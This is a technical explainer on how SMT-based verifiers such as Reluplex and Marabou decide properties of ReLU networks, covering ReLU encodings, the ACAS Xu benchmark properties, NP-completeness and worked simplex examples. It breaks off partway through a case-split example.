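# Reluplex and Marabou: how SMT-based verifiers decide properties of ReLU networks, and whether model checkers reach the same verdicts

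## What do these tools decide about a neural network?

Reluplex and Marabou are programs that decide whether a neural network can violate a given requirement. The user supplies a trained network, a region of allowed inputs and a requirement on the outputs. The program either finds an allowed input whose output violates the requirement or proves that no such input exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older program. Marabou succeeded it in 2019 and reached version 2.0 in 2024. Both are tools for formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove facts about hardware and software. Model checkers, a family of verification tools dating from the 1980s, can do the same task, and a few research groups have run both kinds of tool on the same networks.

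The usual alternative is testing, in which engineers run the network on many sample inputs and look at the outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so a network that does well on a large sample may still go wrong at an input outside it. This limitation matters in aviation, where earlier certification work on collision avoidance ran 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered even that many insufficient to prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faulty behaviour.

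### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network passes numbers from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each node in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. In the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x). A ReLU is called active when its input is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs 0. The values of a hidden layer are Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Wᵢ is the layer's weight matrix and Bᵢ is its bias vector. The output layer usually has no ReLU, so its values can be negative. Training fixes the weights and biases before verification, so a verifier treats them as constants.

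Katz and colleagues use a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x and two hidden nodes, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. For x = 0.5, the first node is active and outputs 0.5, the second is inactive and outputs 0, and the network outputs 0.5. For every x from 0 to 1, the output equals the input.

A property here is a statement of the form "if the input lies in this region, the output lies in that one". Liu and colleagues write it as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where f is the function the network computes, X is the set of allowed inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The property is false if even one input in X gives an output outside Y. For the toy network, "if x is between 0 and 1, the output is below 0.5" is false, and "if x is between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1" is true.

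### Why SAT means that the property fails

A program cannot check infinitely many inputs one at a time, so the verifiers negate the property and search for a counterexample, which is an input x in X whose output f(x) lies outside Y. The query consists of the network, the allowed inputs and the negated property.

The tool returns SAT (satisfiable) if the query has a solution, which means the property fails, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if it has none, which means the property holds. For the toy network's false property, the query requires an input between 0 and 1 and an output of at least 0.5. The tool returns SAT, with x = 0.5 as one possible counterexample. For the true property, the query requires an output above 1, and the tool returns UNSAT.

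SAT commonly means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT means that the property holds. Newcomers often read these labels the wrong way round, since "satisfied" sounds like good news. The field's annual contest follows this convention. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each specification in the contest defines a counterexample, so a tool proves a property by showing that its specification is unsatisfiable. The results in *NNV* (2020), which compare another verifier with Reluplex and Marabou, reverse the labels, using SAT for safe networks and UNSAT for unsafe ones. Anyone who copies verdicts from several papers into one table has to check which convention each paper uses, or verdicts that agree will appear to conflict.

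Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the input that comes with it through the network, but an UNSAT answer covers every input in the region, so no single run can confirm it. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) notes that Reluplex and Marabou determine only whether some output meets the unsafe condition, whereas reachability methods compute the whole set of possible outputs.

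### Sound, complete, or out of time

A method is sound if every SAT or UNSAT answer it returns is correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns one of these answers for every query. Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex rules are sound and complete. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but their program uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. They added checks to keep these errors small but say the checks do not guarantee soundness, so the program can still return a wrong answer.

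Authors define soundness and completeness slightly differently. Here, a verifier is unsound if it wrongly answers "holds" or wrongly reports a violation. Liu and colleagues count only the first error as unsoundness and treat the second as a failure of completeness.

Completeness does not limit how long a verifier may take to answer. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding these queries is NP-complete, so in practice the worst-case running time may grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Every experiment therefore sets a time limit, and a tool that reaches it without an answer has timed out. A timeout depends on the tool, the computer and the limit, and it leaves the property undecided. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of PyRAT call their verifier complete for ReLU networks, given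 enough time. Ladner and colleagues include the time limit in the definition of an instance, but below, an instance is one network paired with one property.

Only SAT and UNSAT decide a property, and some searches end with neither. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) presents FANNet+, a tool built on a model checker. To keep the search manageable, FANNet+ divides the range of each input into segments, then lets some inputs vary over a whole segment while it holds the others at randomly chosen values. Any violation it finds lies in the allowed region. If it finds none, there may still be one among the points it skipped, so it reports NF ("no counterexample found") rather than UNSAT.

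### SMT solvers and model checkers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution when its symbols have a fixed mathematical meaning. In the theory of linear real arithmetic, the variables are real numbers and the basic statements are linear equations and inequalities such as 2x + y ≤ 3, which a formula can join with "and", "or" and "not". Solvers commonly split the work between two components. One chooses which basic statements to treat as true, and the other checks whether any numbers satisfy all the chosen statements at once. When the check fails, the solver backs up and makes a different choice. If every choice fails, the formula is unsatisfiable. Reluplex is an SMT solver whose theory adds the ReLU function to linear arithmetic, so it can take a network and a negated property as one set of constraints.

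A model checker decides whether a system that moves from state to state satisfies a specification. It works on a model that lists the possible states, which of them are initial, and which state can follow which. The checker explores the reachable states and, if it finds a violation, reports the path that led there. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, trace the method to two independent inventions in the 1980s, one by Clarke and Emerson and the other by Queille and Sifakis. They also give a warning that matters for neural networks: exhaustive exploration is sound and complete for the model, but whoever simplifies the system to obtain that model must account for any differences between the two.

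SMT-based verifiers and model checkers overlap, because many model checkers use an SMT solver for their hard questions. *FANNet* (2019), the predecessor of FANNet+, describes its model checker, nuXmv, as SMT-based. ESBMC, a checker for C programs, is also SMT-based, and *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) used it to examine networks written as code. Much of the difference between Reluplex and a model checker lies in how each represents the network and which inputs it covers.

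### The ACAS Xu networks

Most published comparisons use a set of 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft, the "ownship", whether to turn when another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory requirements on certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues report that networks approximating the table need less than 3 megabytes. However, it is not obvious what advice the networks give for inputs between the table's entries.

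Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance from the ownship to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the bearing to the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- v_own, the speed of the ownship, in feet per second
- v_int, the speed of the intruder, in feet per second

Both angles are measured counterclockwise and lie between −π and π. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear-of-conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3. The lowest score determines the advisory, whereas most image classifiers use the highest. The network has six hidden layers. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives the size of each as 50 nodes, for a total of 300 ReLUs.

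The previous advisory and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network is used. The previous advisory can be COC, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right, and τ can be 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds. There is one network for each combination, 45 in all, numbered by the positions of the two values in these lists. Network 2_3, for example, is used when the previous advisory was weak left and τ is 5 seconds.

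Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks. The comparisons between tools mostly concern the first four, which the appendix to their paper states as follows.

| Property | Input region | Required output | Intended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1500 | all 45 |
| 2 | ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 | COC score not the highest | the 36 whose previous advisory was not COC |
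| 3 | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 | COC score not the lowest | all except 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9 |
| 4 | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ = 0, v_own ≥ 1000, 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC score not the lowest | all except 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9 |

Properties 1 and 2 describe a slow intruder about 17 kilometres away or more. Property 2 requires that clear-of-conflict (COC) never be the worst of the five options, which is a modest requirement at that distance. Properties 3 and 4 place the intruder roughly 500 metres away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. In property 3 it flies towards the ownship, and in property 4 it flies away, but more slowly than the ownship. In both cases the network must not advise COC. A counterexample to property 3 is therefore a point in the narrow region given in the table where the COC score is no higher than any of the other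 four scores.

The last column of the table matters most for networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9. In these networks the previous advisory was COC and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation, so "all clear" may be reasonable advice even with an intruder straight ahead. Later studies nevertheless ran the four properties on all 45 networks, and the competition still does. Ladner and colleagues count 186 ACAS Xu instances, with properties 1 to 4 on every network and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Each instance has a time limit of 116 seconds. A SAT verdict for property 3 on network 1_7 can therefore be correct without indicating a fault in the network.

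### When do two answers conflict?

Naseer and colleagues ran FANNet+ alongside Reluplex and Marabou to check whether the results were consistent, and did not compare speed. The comparisons that follow also cover consistency: which pairs of answers agree, which conflict, and which have no bearing on each other when two tools receive the same network and property.

| | SAT | UNSAT | NF | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
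| **SAT** | agree | conflict | no bearing | no bearing |
| **UNSAT** | conflict | agree | no bearing | no bearing |
| **NF** | no bearing | no bearing | no bearing | no bearing |
| **Timeout** | no bearing | no bearing | no bearing | no bearing |

Two SAT answers agree even if their counterexamples differ, since one violation makes a property false. If one tool returns SAT and the other returns NF, the incomplete search missed a violation, which such a search can do. UNSAT beside NF is the easiest pair to misread, because neither tool found a counterexample and the results look alike. The NF is at most weak evidence for the UNSAT, like a long run of tests that found no violation.

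Two tools contradict each other only when one returns SAT and the other returns UNSAT. In that case, either one of them is wrong or they received different queries. It makes sense to check the counterexample from the SAT result first, because anyone can run the network on it. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation and accept its answer only if its counterexample is valid.

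The only conclusive verdict FANNet+ can return is SAT, which means that the property is violated. Its verdict can therefore match a SAT result from Reluplex or Marabou, or contradict an UNSAT result, but it can never confirm that a property holds.

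## How is a ReLU network written as constraints?

Most of the constraints in a query are linear, and linear programming solvers routinely handle large sets of them. Each weighted sum in the network is a linear equation, and limits on the inputs are linear inequalities. ReLUs are harder to handle because no set of linear constraints joined by "and" can describe them exactly. The points that satisfy such a set always form a convex shape, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The graph of max(0, x) is not convex because it bends at zero.

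### The small network in full

In the two-node network from the previous section, Katz and colleagues call the input v₁₁, the hidden nodes v₂₁ and v₂₂, and the output v₃₁. They give each hidden node two variables. The backward-facing variable, marked b, is the weighted sum from the previous layer. The forward-facing variable, marked f, is the value the node passes on after the ReLU. Three linear equations describe the connections between layers. Each has an auxiliary variable (a₁, a₂ or a₃) whose lower and upper bounds are both 0.

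| Equation in the paper | Meaning once the auxiliary variable is 0 |
|---|---|
| a₁ = −v₁₁ + v₂₁ᵇ | v₂₁ᵇ = v₁₁ |
| a₂ = v₁₁ + v₂₂ᵇ | v₂₂ᵇ = −v₁₁ |
| a₃ = −v₂₁ᶠ − v₂₂ᶠ + v₃₁ | v₃₁ = v₂₁ᶠ + v₂₂ᶠ |

Two ReLU constraints complete the network: v₂₁ᶠ = max(0, v₂₁ᵇ) and v₂₂ᶠ = max(0, v₂₂ᵇ). Substituting them into the third equation gives v₃₁ = max(0, v₁₁) + max(0, −v₁₁), which is the absolute value of the input.

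The printed equations compute the absolute value of the input, so an input of −1 gives an output of 1. The paper says the output is always identical to the input, which is true only when the input is not negative. To copy its input, the network would need a weight of −1 rather than 1 between the second hidden node and the output. The error does not change the result of the paper's worked example, which restricts the input v₁₁ to the range from 0 to 1 and the output v₃₁ to the range from 0.5 to 1. If the input range were −1 to −0.5 instead, the printed equations would give SAT and the description in words would give UNSAT. This report uses the printed equations from here on.

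The same method works for larger networks. For an ACAS Xu network, it gives 610 variables (5 inputs, 5 outputs and a pair for each of the 300 ReLUs), 305 equations and 300 ReLU constraints, not counting any that the property adds. There are three common ways to write the ReLU constraints.

### If-then-else

SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, has an if-then-else operator, `ite`. Katz and colleagues used it to give ReLUs to general-purpose solvers:

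```
(assert (= y (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))
```

The line means that y equals x if x is at least 0, and otherwise equals 0. It is exact, needs no extra constants, and works in any SMT solver for linear real arithmetic. But it adds work during solving. The component that handles linear arithmetic accepts only constraints joined by "and", while an if-then-else is a choice between two sets of such constraints. The solver's other component therefore has to choose a case for each ReLU before the arithmetic can start.

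Two ReLUs give four combinations. For the paper's query, with an input from 0 to 1 and an output from 0.5 to 1, the results are as follows.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | What the linear constraints imply | Solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | v₁₁ ≥ 0 and v₃₁ = v₁₁ | yes, any input from 0.5 to 1 |
| inactive | active | v₁₁ ≤ 0 and v₃₁ = −v₁₁ | no, only v₁₁ = 0 is allowed, and it gives 0 |
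| active | active | v₁₁ = 0 and v₃₁ = 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | v₁₁ = 0 and v₃₁ = 0 | no |

(An input of exactly 0 fits both cases of a ReLU, which is harmless because both give 0.)

Each row is a linear problem that a solver can settle quickly, but a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ rows. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A solver can stop at the first row with a solution, and it can often discard many rows at once when a few choices contradict each other, but in the worst case it has to go through them all. Katz and colleagues report that this worst case also occurs in practice, which limits the approach to very small networks.

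### Mixed-integer constraints with a large constant

A second encoding suits mixed-integer programming solvers, which handle linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, Katz and colleagues add two variables, b_on and b_off, that can only be 0 or 1. The ReLU is active when b_on is 1 and inactive when b_off is 1. The first column below lists the six constraints, in which M is a very large positive constant. The other two columns show what remains of each constraint in each case.

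| Constraint | Active (b_on = 1, b_off = 0) | Inactive (b_on = 0, b_off = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| b_on + b_off = 1 | true | true |
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| x − y − M·b_off ≤ 0 | x ≤ y | x − y ≤ M |
| x − y + M·b_off ≥ 0 | x ≥ y | x − y ≥ −M |
| y − M·b_on ≤ 0 | y ≤ M | y ≤ 0 |
| x − M·b_on ≤ 0 | x ≤ M | x ≤ 0 |

In the active column, the third and fourth rows force y = x, so y ≥ 0 rules out a negative x. In the inactive column, the second and fifth rows force y = 0, and the last row requires x ≤ 0. The constraints that still contain M have no effect as long as M is larger than |x| for every allowed input.

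The encoding is therefore correct only if M is large enough. If M is 10 and some allowed input drives x to 12, neither column has a solution, so the encoding omits a real behaviour of the network and the solver may return UNSAT when a counterexample exists. A huge M avoids this but makes the search harder. Mixed-integer solvers usually start by letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, because the problem is then purely linear. With M at one million and b_on at 0.00001, x = −5 and y = 10 satisfy all six constraints, although a ReLU would output 0 for that x. The first linear problem then gives almost no information about the network, and the solver has to split cases.

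A common remedy is to replace M with separate limits for each ReLU. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) use a version with a single 0-or-1 variable δ and bounds l ≤ x ≤ u: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·δ and y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ). They compute the bounds by passing the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. In the small network, inputs from 0 to 1 put v₂₁ᵇ between 0 and 1 and v₂₂ᵇ between −1 and 0. These bounds are enough to make the first ReLU active and the second inactive, so neither needs to be split.

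This encoding needs bounds for every node. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that suitable bounds are guaranteed only when the query bounds every input. Property 1 of ACAS Xu, as Katz and colleagues state it, sets a minimum distance but no maximum, so a user of this encoding has to add one, such as the 60,760-foot upper limit in property 7.

### A ReLU predicate

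Katz and colleagues instead extended linear real arithmetic with a predicate, ReLU(x, y), which is true exactly when y = max(0, x). For the small network, the two ReLU constraints become ReLU(v₂₁ᵇ, v₂₁ᶠ) and ReLU(v₂₂ᵇ, v₂₂ᶠ). The query is then a list of statements joined by "and", with no cases, 0-or-1 variables or constant M.

There are still 2ⁿ possible combinations, but the solver no longer has to choose among them at the start, and the Reluplex procedure can put off a case split until it needs one. However, off-the-shelf solvers do not support the predicate, so someone has to build a solver that does. That solver must also be correct, whereas the other two encodings rely on general-purpose programs with many other users.

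### Negating the property

Property 1 limits the COC score to 1500, so a violation is a single inequality on the outputs, COC > 1500. The basic procedure that Reluplex extends accepts =, ≤ and ≥ but not strict inequalities, although Katz and colleagues note that extensions can handle them. Replacing > with ≥ counts the boundary as a violation, which seldom matters but can change the verdict. For example, the small network's output is at most 1 for every input from 0 to 1, so the property "at most 1" holds. But a query with v₃₁ ≥ 1 has the solution v₁₁ = 1, so a correct solver returns SAT.

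Properties that compare scores take more than one inequality. Property 3 fails when the COC score is the lowest, counting ties:

COC ≤ weak left, and COC ≤ weak right, and COC ≤ strong left, and COC ≤ strong right.

These four inequalities are joined by "and", so they go into one query together with the network and the input region. Property 2 requires that COC not be the highest score, and it is encoded the same way with the signs reversed.

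A requirement that a score *be* the lowest turns out differently. Property 5 covers a nearby intruder approaching from the left and requires strong right to have the lowest score. It fails if any of the other four scores is lower:

COC < strong right, or weak left < strong right, or weak right < strong right, or strong left < strong right.

A solver that accepts only "and" needs four queries here, one for each inequality. One SAT result shows that the property fails, but the property holds only if all four queries return UNSAT. If three return UNSAT and the fourth times out, the property is undecided. Property 6 requires COC to have the lowest score when the intruder is far away, and it covers two separate ranges of bearing, one on each side. Each range needs four queries, one for each possible violation, so the property needs eight in total. A single published verdict for a property like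 this can therefore combine the results of several solver runs. Liu and colleagues describe a similar restriction in optimisation-based verifiers, which usually require the region of violating outputs to be convex.

The separate queries can run at the same time, which makes verification faster. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested whether small changes to an input could move any score of an ACAS Xu network by more than a set amount. A violation in any one score breaks this property, so its negation is a disjunction. For the slowest of their test points, checking the parts of the disjunction one after another took 38,161 seconds, and spreading them over five machines took 9,145 seconds. Katz and colleagues also describe a stronger property that compares every pair of nearby inputs across a whole region. Encoding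 it takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Their program could handle this property only for networks with a few dozen nodes.

Bunel and colleagues replace the separate queries with one by building the property into the network. They add layers that reduce the property to a single number, which is negative when the property fails, and then search for an input that makes it negative. An "or" between two conditions becomes the larger of two values, which Liu and colleagues write using a ReLU as max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. The combined query has a few more ReLUs.

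Most users today leave the ReLU constraints to the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, the query language of the annual competition, as the de facto standard and a subset of SMT-LIB. A VNN-LIB file contains only the constraints on inputs and outputs, which can be combined with "and" and "or". The network comes in a separate file, and each tool chooses how to encode it. Two tools can therefore start from identical files and still solve different sets of constraints. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) found that the first version of the language allowed such differences. It had no formal syntax, solvers had implemented incompatible variants, and users could not specify whether they meant real numbers or the floating-point numbers that computers use to run a network. Version 2.0 defines exactly when a query is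 satisfiable and adds a `real` type, which lets users permit a solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers.

### Why no encoding makes the problem easy

Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete and gave a proof, which later needed repair. This would mean that the problem is in NP, so every SAT answer has short evidence that a program can check quickly. It would also mean that the problem is NP-hard, so a program could solve any other problem in NP by translating it into this one with modest effort. An encoding that made every query easy would therefore make all of those problems easy too, and nobody knows how to do that.

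For the second part, they translate a known NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables joined by "or", and the task is to make every clause true at once. Take inputs that are 0 for false and 1 for true. Three small pieces of network, called gadgets, then do the work:

- Negation computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1.
- Disjunction computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where the q's are the three entries of a clause. The result is 0 if all three are 0, and exactly 1 if at least one is 1.
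- Conjunction adds up the results for all n clauses, and the property requires the sum to be n.

For a clause such as "A or not B or C", the inputs to the disjunction gadget are A, 1 − B and C. The final sum reaches n only if every clause is true, so any input that meets the constraints satisfies the formula.

The remaining problem is that network inputs are real numbers, and linear bounds can restrict them to the range from 0 to 1 but not to 0 and 1 alone. For each input, Katz and colleagues add a gadget that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and they require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They state that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass, but Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that this is wrong. Every input from 0 to 1 passes. At x = 2ε, for example, both terms are 0, which lies in the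 permitted range.

The error breaks the printed proof. If every input is 0.5, then every negation also gives 0.5, the three entries of each clause add up to 1.5, and every disjunction gadget returns 1. The sum is then n for any formula, so even an unsatisfiable formula comes out as SAT.

To repair the test, Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ and require the result to be 0. The first two terms are the small network again, which computes the distance between x and ½. That distance is ½ only when x is 0 or 1, so only those two values pass. An extended version of the Reluplex paper also corrects the test, in a slightly different way.

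Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the first part of the proof. Katz and colleagues use the counterexample as evidence for a SAT answer, but they do not show that there is always one short enough to write down. This matters because a real number can have endless digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Once those are fixed, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. Their argument also implies that a short counterexample always exists. This fills the gap, so the original conclusion, which Sälzer and Lange never doubted, still holds.

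Their proof also shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. Without such a limit, it is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

### General solvers on the same queries

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and solvers often do much better on the queries people pose in practice. Katz and colleagues tested existing solvers on eight simple queries about two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks. Each query required one output to be at least some constant. All eight were satisfiable, and each solver had four hours per query. Four general SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSAT) received the if-then-else encoding, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, received the six constraints with M.

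| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Time for each solved query, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSAT | 2 | 2040, 9780 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Reluplex | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |

The authors say the SMT solvers did poorly because they have no direct support for ReLUs and calculate with exact fractions, which is much slower than floating-point arithmetic. According to its logs, Gurobi finished almost at once whenever it could solve a query without case splitting and timed out whenever it could not.

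The explanation is plausible, but Reluplex differed from the SMT solvers in both encoding and arithmetic, and the test does not separate the effects of the two. Gurobi's encoding used a general large M rather than bounds computed for each ReLU, and tighter bounds might have reduced its splitting. Every query was satisfiable, so the test also does not measure how well the solvers prove that a property holds, which requires ruling out every combination.

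Yices, MathSAT, Gurobi and Reluplex all solved the first two queries, and Gurobi and Reluplex both solved the third. Their verdicts did not conflict, which is a small first check on whether the solvers agree. Only Reluplex finished the other five queries.

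## How does Reluplex reach a verdict?

Reluplex gives every variable in the query a trial value, then corrects the values that break a constraint, one at a time. If every constraint then holds, the values describe a counterexample and the verdict is SAT. If Reluplex can show that no correction will work, the verdict is UNSAT. It handles the linear constraints with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Katz and colleagues added rules for the ReLUs and named the result Reluplex, short for "ReLU with Simplex".

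### Simplex as a search for a feasible point

Simplex is best known for finding the best solution to a linear problem. Its first phase looks for any point that satisfies the constraints, and its second phase moves from there to the best one. A verifier only has to determine whether any point satisfies the constraints, so Reluplex uses only the first phase.

The method works on a tableau, a set of linear equations that each express one variable in terms of others. The variables on the left-hand sides are basic, and the rest are non-basic. Each variable has a current value and lower and upper bounds, which may be infinite. Every value starts at 0, which satisfies all the equations because the constants in the query become bounds rather than parts of equations, but may violate some of the bounds. The search then tries to bring every value within its bounds while keeping the equations satisfied.

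Simplex uses two operations. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates every basic variable that depends on it. A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by solving an equation for the non-basic variable and substituting the result into the other equations. Pivoting rewrites the equations without changing the current values or the set of solutions.

If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, one update corrects it. A basic variable's value is computed from the non-basic variables, so simplex must first pivot, which swaps the basic variable with a non-basic one, and then update it. The non-basic variable chosen for the swap must have slack, meaning it can move in the direction that helps without leaving its own bounds. Suppose x = 2y − z and x is too small. Then y has slack if it is below its upper bound, and z has slack if it is above its lower bound. If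 neither has slack, x is already as large as the bounds permit, and the failure rule returns UNSAT.

In a small example, s = p + q, where p and q must lie between 0 and 1 and s must be at least 1.5. All three start at 0, so s is too small. Simplex pivots s with p, which gives p = s − q, and raises s to 1.5. This makes p equal to 1.5, which is too large. Simplex then pivots p with q, which gives q = s − p, and lowers p to 1. This makes q equal to 0.5, so every value is within its bounds and the search succeeds. If s had to be at least 3, the same steps would end with p = 1 and q = 2. To bring q down to 1, simplex would have to lower s or raise p, but s is at its lower bound and p is at its upper bound, so the failure rule applies.

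Often several variables have slack, and a poor sequence of choices can make the algorithm loop. Long-established strategies prevent this, such as Bland's rule, which always picks the eligible variable that comes first in a fixed order.

### The rules for ReLUs

Simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds, and Reluplex also lets them temporarily violate ReLU constraints. Each ReLU node has a backward-facing variable b and a forward-facing variable f, and f may differ from max(0, b) during the search. Reluplex has five rules for handling ReLUs.

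| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | the ReLU is broken, b is non-basic and f is not negative | sets b to the value of f |
| Update_f | the ReLU is broken and f is non-basic | sets f to max(0, b) |
| PivotForRelu | b or f is basic | makes that variable non-basic, so that a repair can follow |
| ReluSplit | the bounds of b allow both signs | creates two branches, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive |
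| ReluSuccess | all bounds and all ReLUs hold | returns SAT |

The first two rules, Update_f and Update_b, each repair a single ReLU. Update_f changes the node's output to match its input, as in an ordinary run of the network. Update_b changes the input to match the output, which is useful when the property requires a certain output. Because each repair accounts for only one ReLU, it can push other variables out of bounds, and simplex then has to correct them.

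The rules can be applied in any order. Katz and colleagues' program first brings every variable within its bounds, then repairs a broken ReLU, and splits only as a last resort.

### A satisfiable query, solved without a split

The query from the previous section restricts the input v₁₁ to [0, 1] and the output v₃₁ to [0.5, 1]. Its three equations already form a tableau, in which a₁, a₂ and a₃ are basic and must equal 0. The forward-facing variables have a lower bound of 0, and the backward-facing variables have no bounds. Katz and colleagues solve the query in five steps.

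| Step | v₃₁ | v₂₁ᶠ | v₂₂ᶠ | v₂₁ᵇ | v₂₂ᵇ | v₁₁ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

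1. The output v₃₁ is below its lower bound. It is non-basic, so an update raises it to 0.5. This also raises a₃ to 0.5.
2. Since a₃ must be 0, Reluplex pivots it with v₂₁ᶠ and sets it back to 0, which raises v₂₁ᶠ to 0.5. All bounds now hold, but the first ReLU is broken, because its input is 0 and its output is 0.5.
3. Update_b raises v₂₁ᵇ to 0.5. This repairs the ReLU but raises a₁ to 0.5.
4. Reluplex pivots a₁ with the network's input v₁₁ and sets a₁ back to 0, which raises v₁₁ to 0.5. Now a₂ is 0.5.
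5. Reluplex pivots a₂ with v₂₂ᵇ and sets a₂ back to 0, which lowers v₂₂ᵇ to −0.5. The second ReLU has a negative input and an output of 0, as it should.

Every bound and ReLU constraint now holds, so Reluplex returns SAT, with an input of 0.5 as the counterexample. The search worked backwards from the required output to an input that produces it, without fixing in advance which ReLUs were active.

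In step 4, Reluplex could instead have reduced a₁ by lowering v₂₁ᵇ to 0, since a₁ = −v₁₁ + v₂₁ᵇ. This would have undone the repair from step 3. Because the rules permit this, a search that relied on repairs alone might never end.

### An unsatisfiable query, solved with one split

If the input ranges from −1 to 1 and the output must be at least 1.2, the correct verdict is UNSAT. The network computes the absolute value of its input, so its output is at most 1.

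Simple interval arithmetic does not establish this. Each hidden node outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the intervals alone allow a sum as high as 2. They do not reflect that the two nodes are never positive at the same time.

Repairs do not settle the query either. If the search begins as it did before, it can reach a point where the input is 1, v₂₁ᵇ is 1, v₂₁ᶠ is 1.2, v₂₂ᵇ is −1 and v₂₂ᶠ is 0. All bounds hold, but the output of the first ReLU is 0.2 too high. Reluplex can lower v₂₁ᶠ to 1, but the two outputs must still add up to 1.2, so v₂₂ᶠ rises to 0.2. This breaks the second ReLU, whose input is −1. Lowering v₂₂ᶠ to 0 raises v₂₁ᶠ back to 1.2, and the two repairs can alternate indefinitely.

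The program therefore counts how often it repairs each ReLU and splits on one when its count reaches five. The count includes the pivots that prepare for a repair. Katz and colleagues chose five because it worked well in their experiments. A split on the first ReLU gives two branches:

| | First ReLU active | First ReLU inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Added constraints | v₂₁ᵇ ≥ 0 and v₂₁ᶠ = v₂₁ᵇ | v₂₁ᵇ ≤ 0 and v₂₁ᶠ = 0 |
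| Remaining inputs | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
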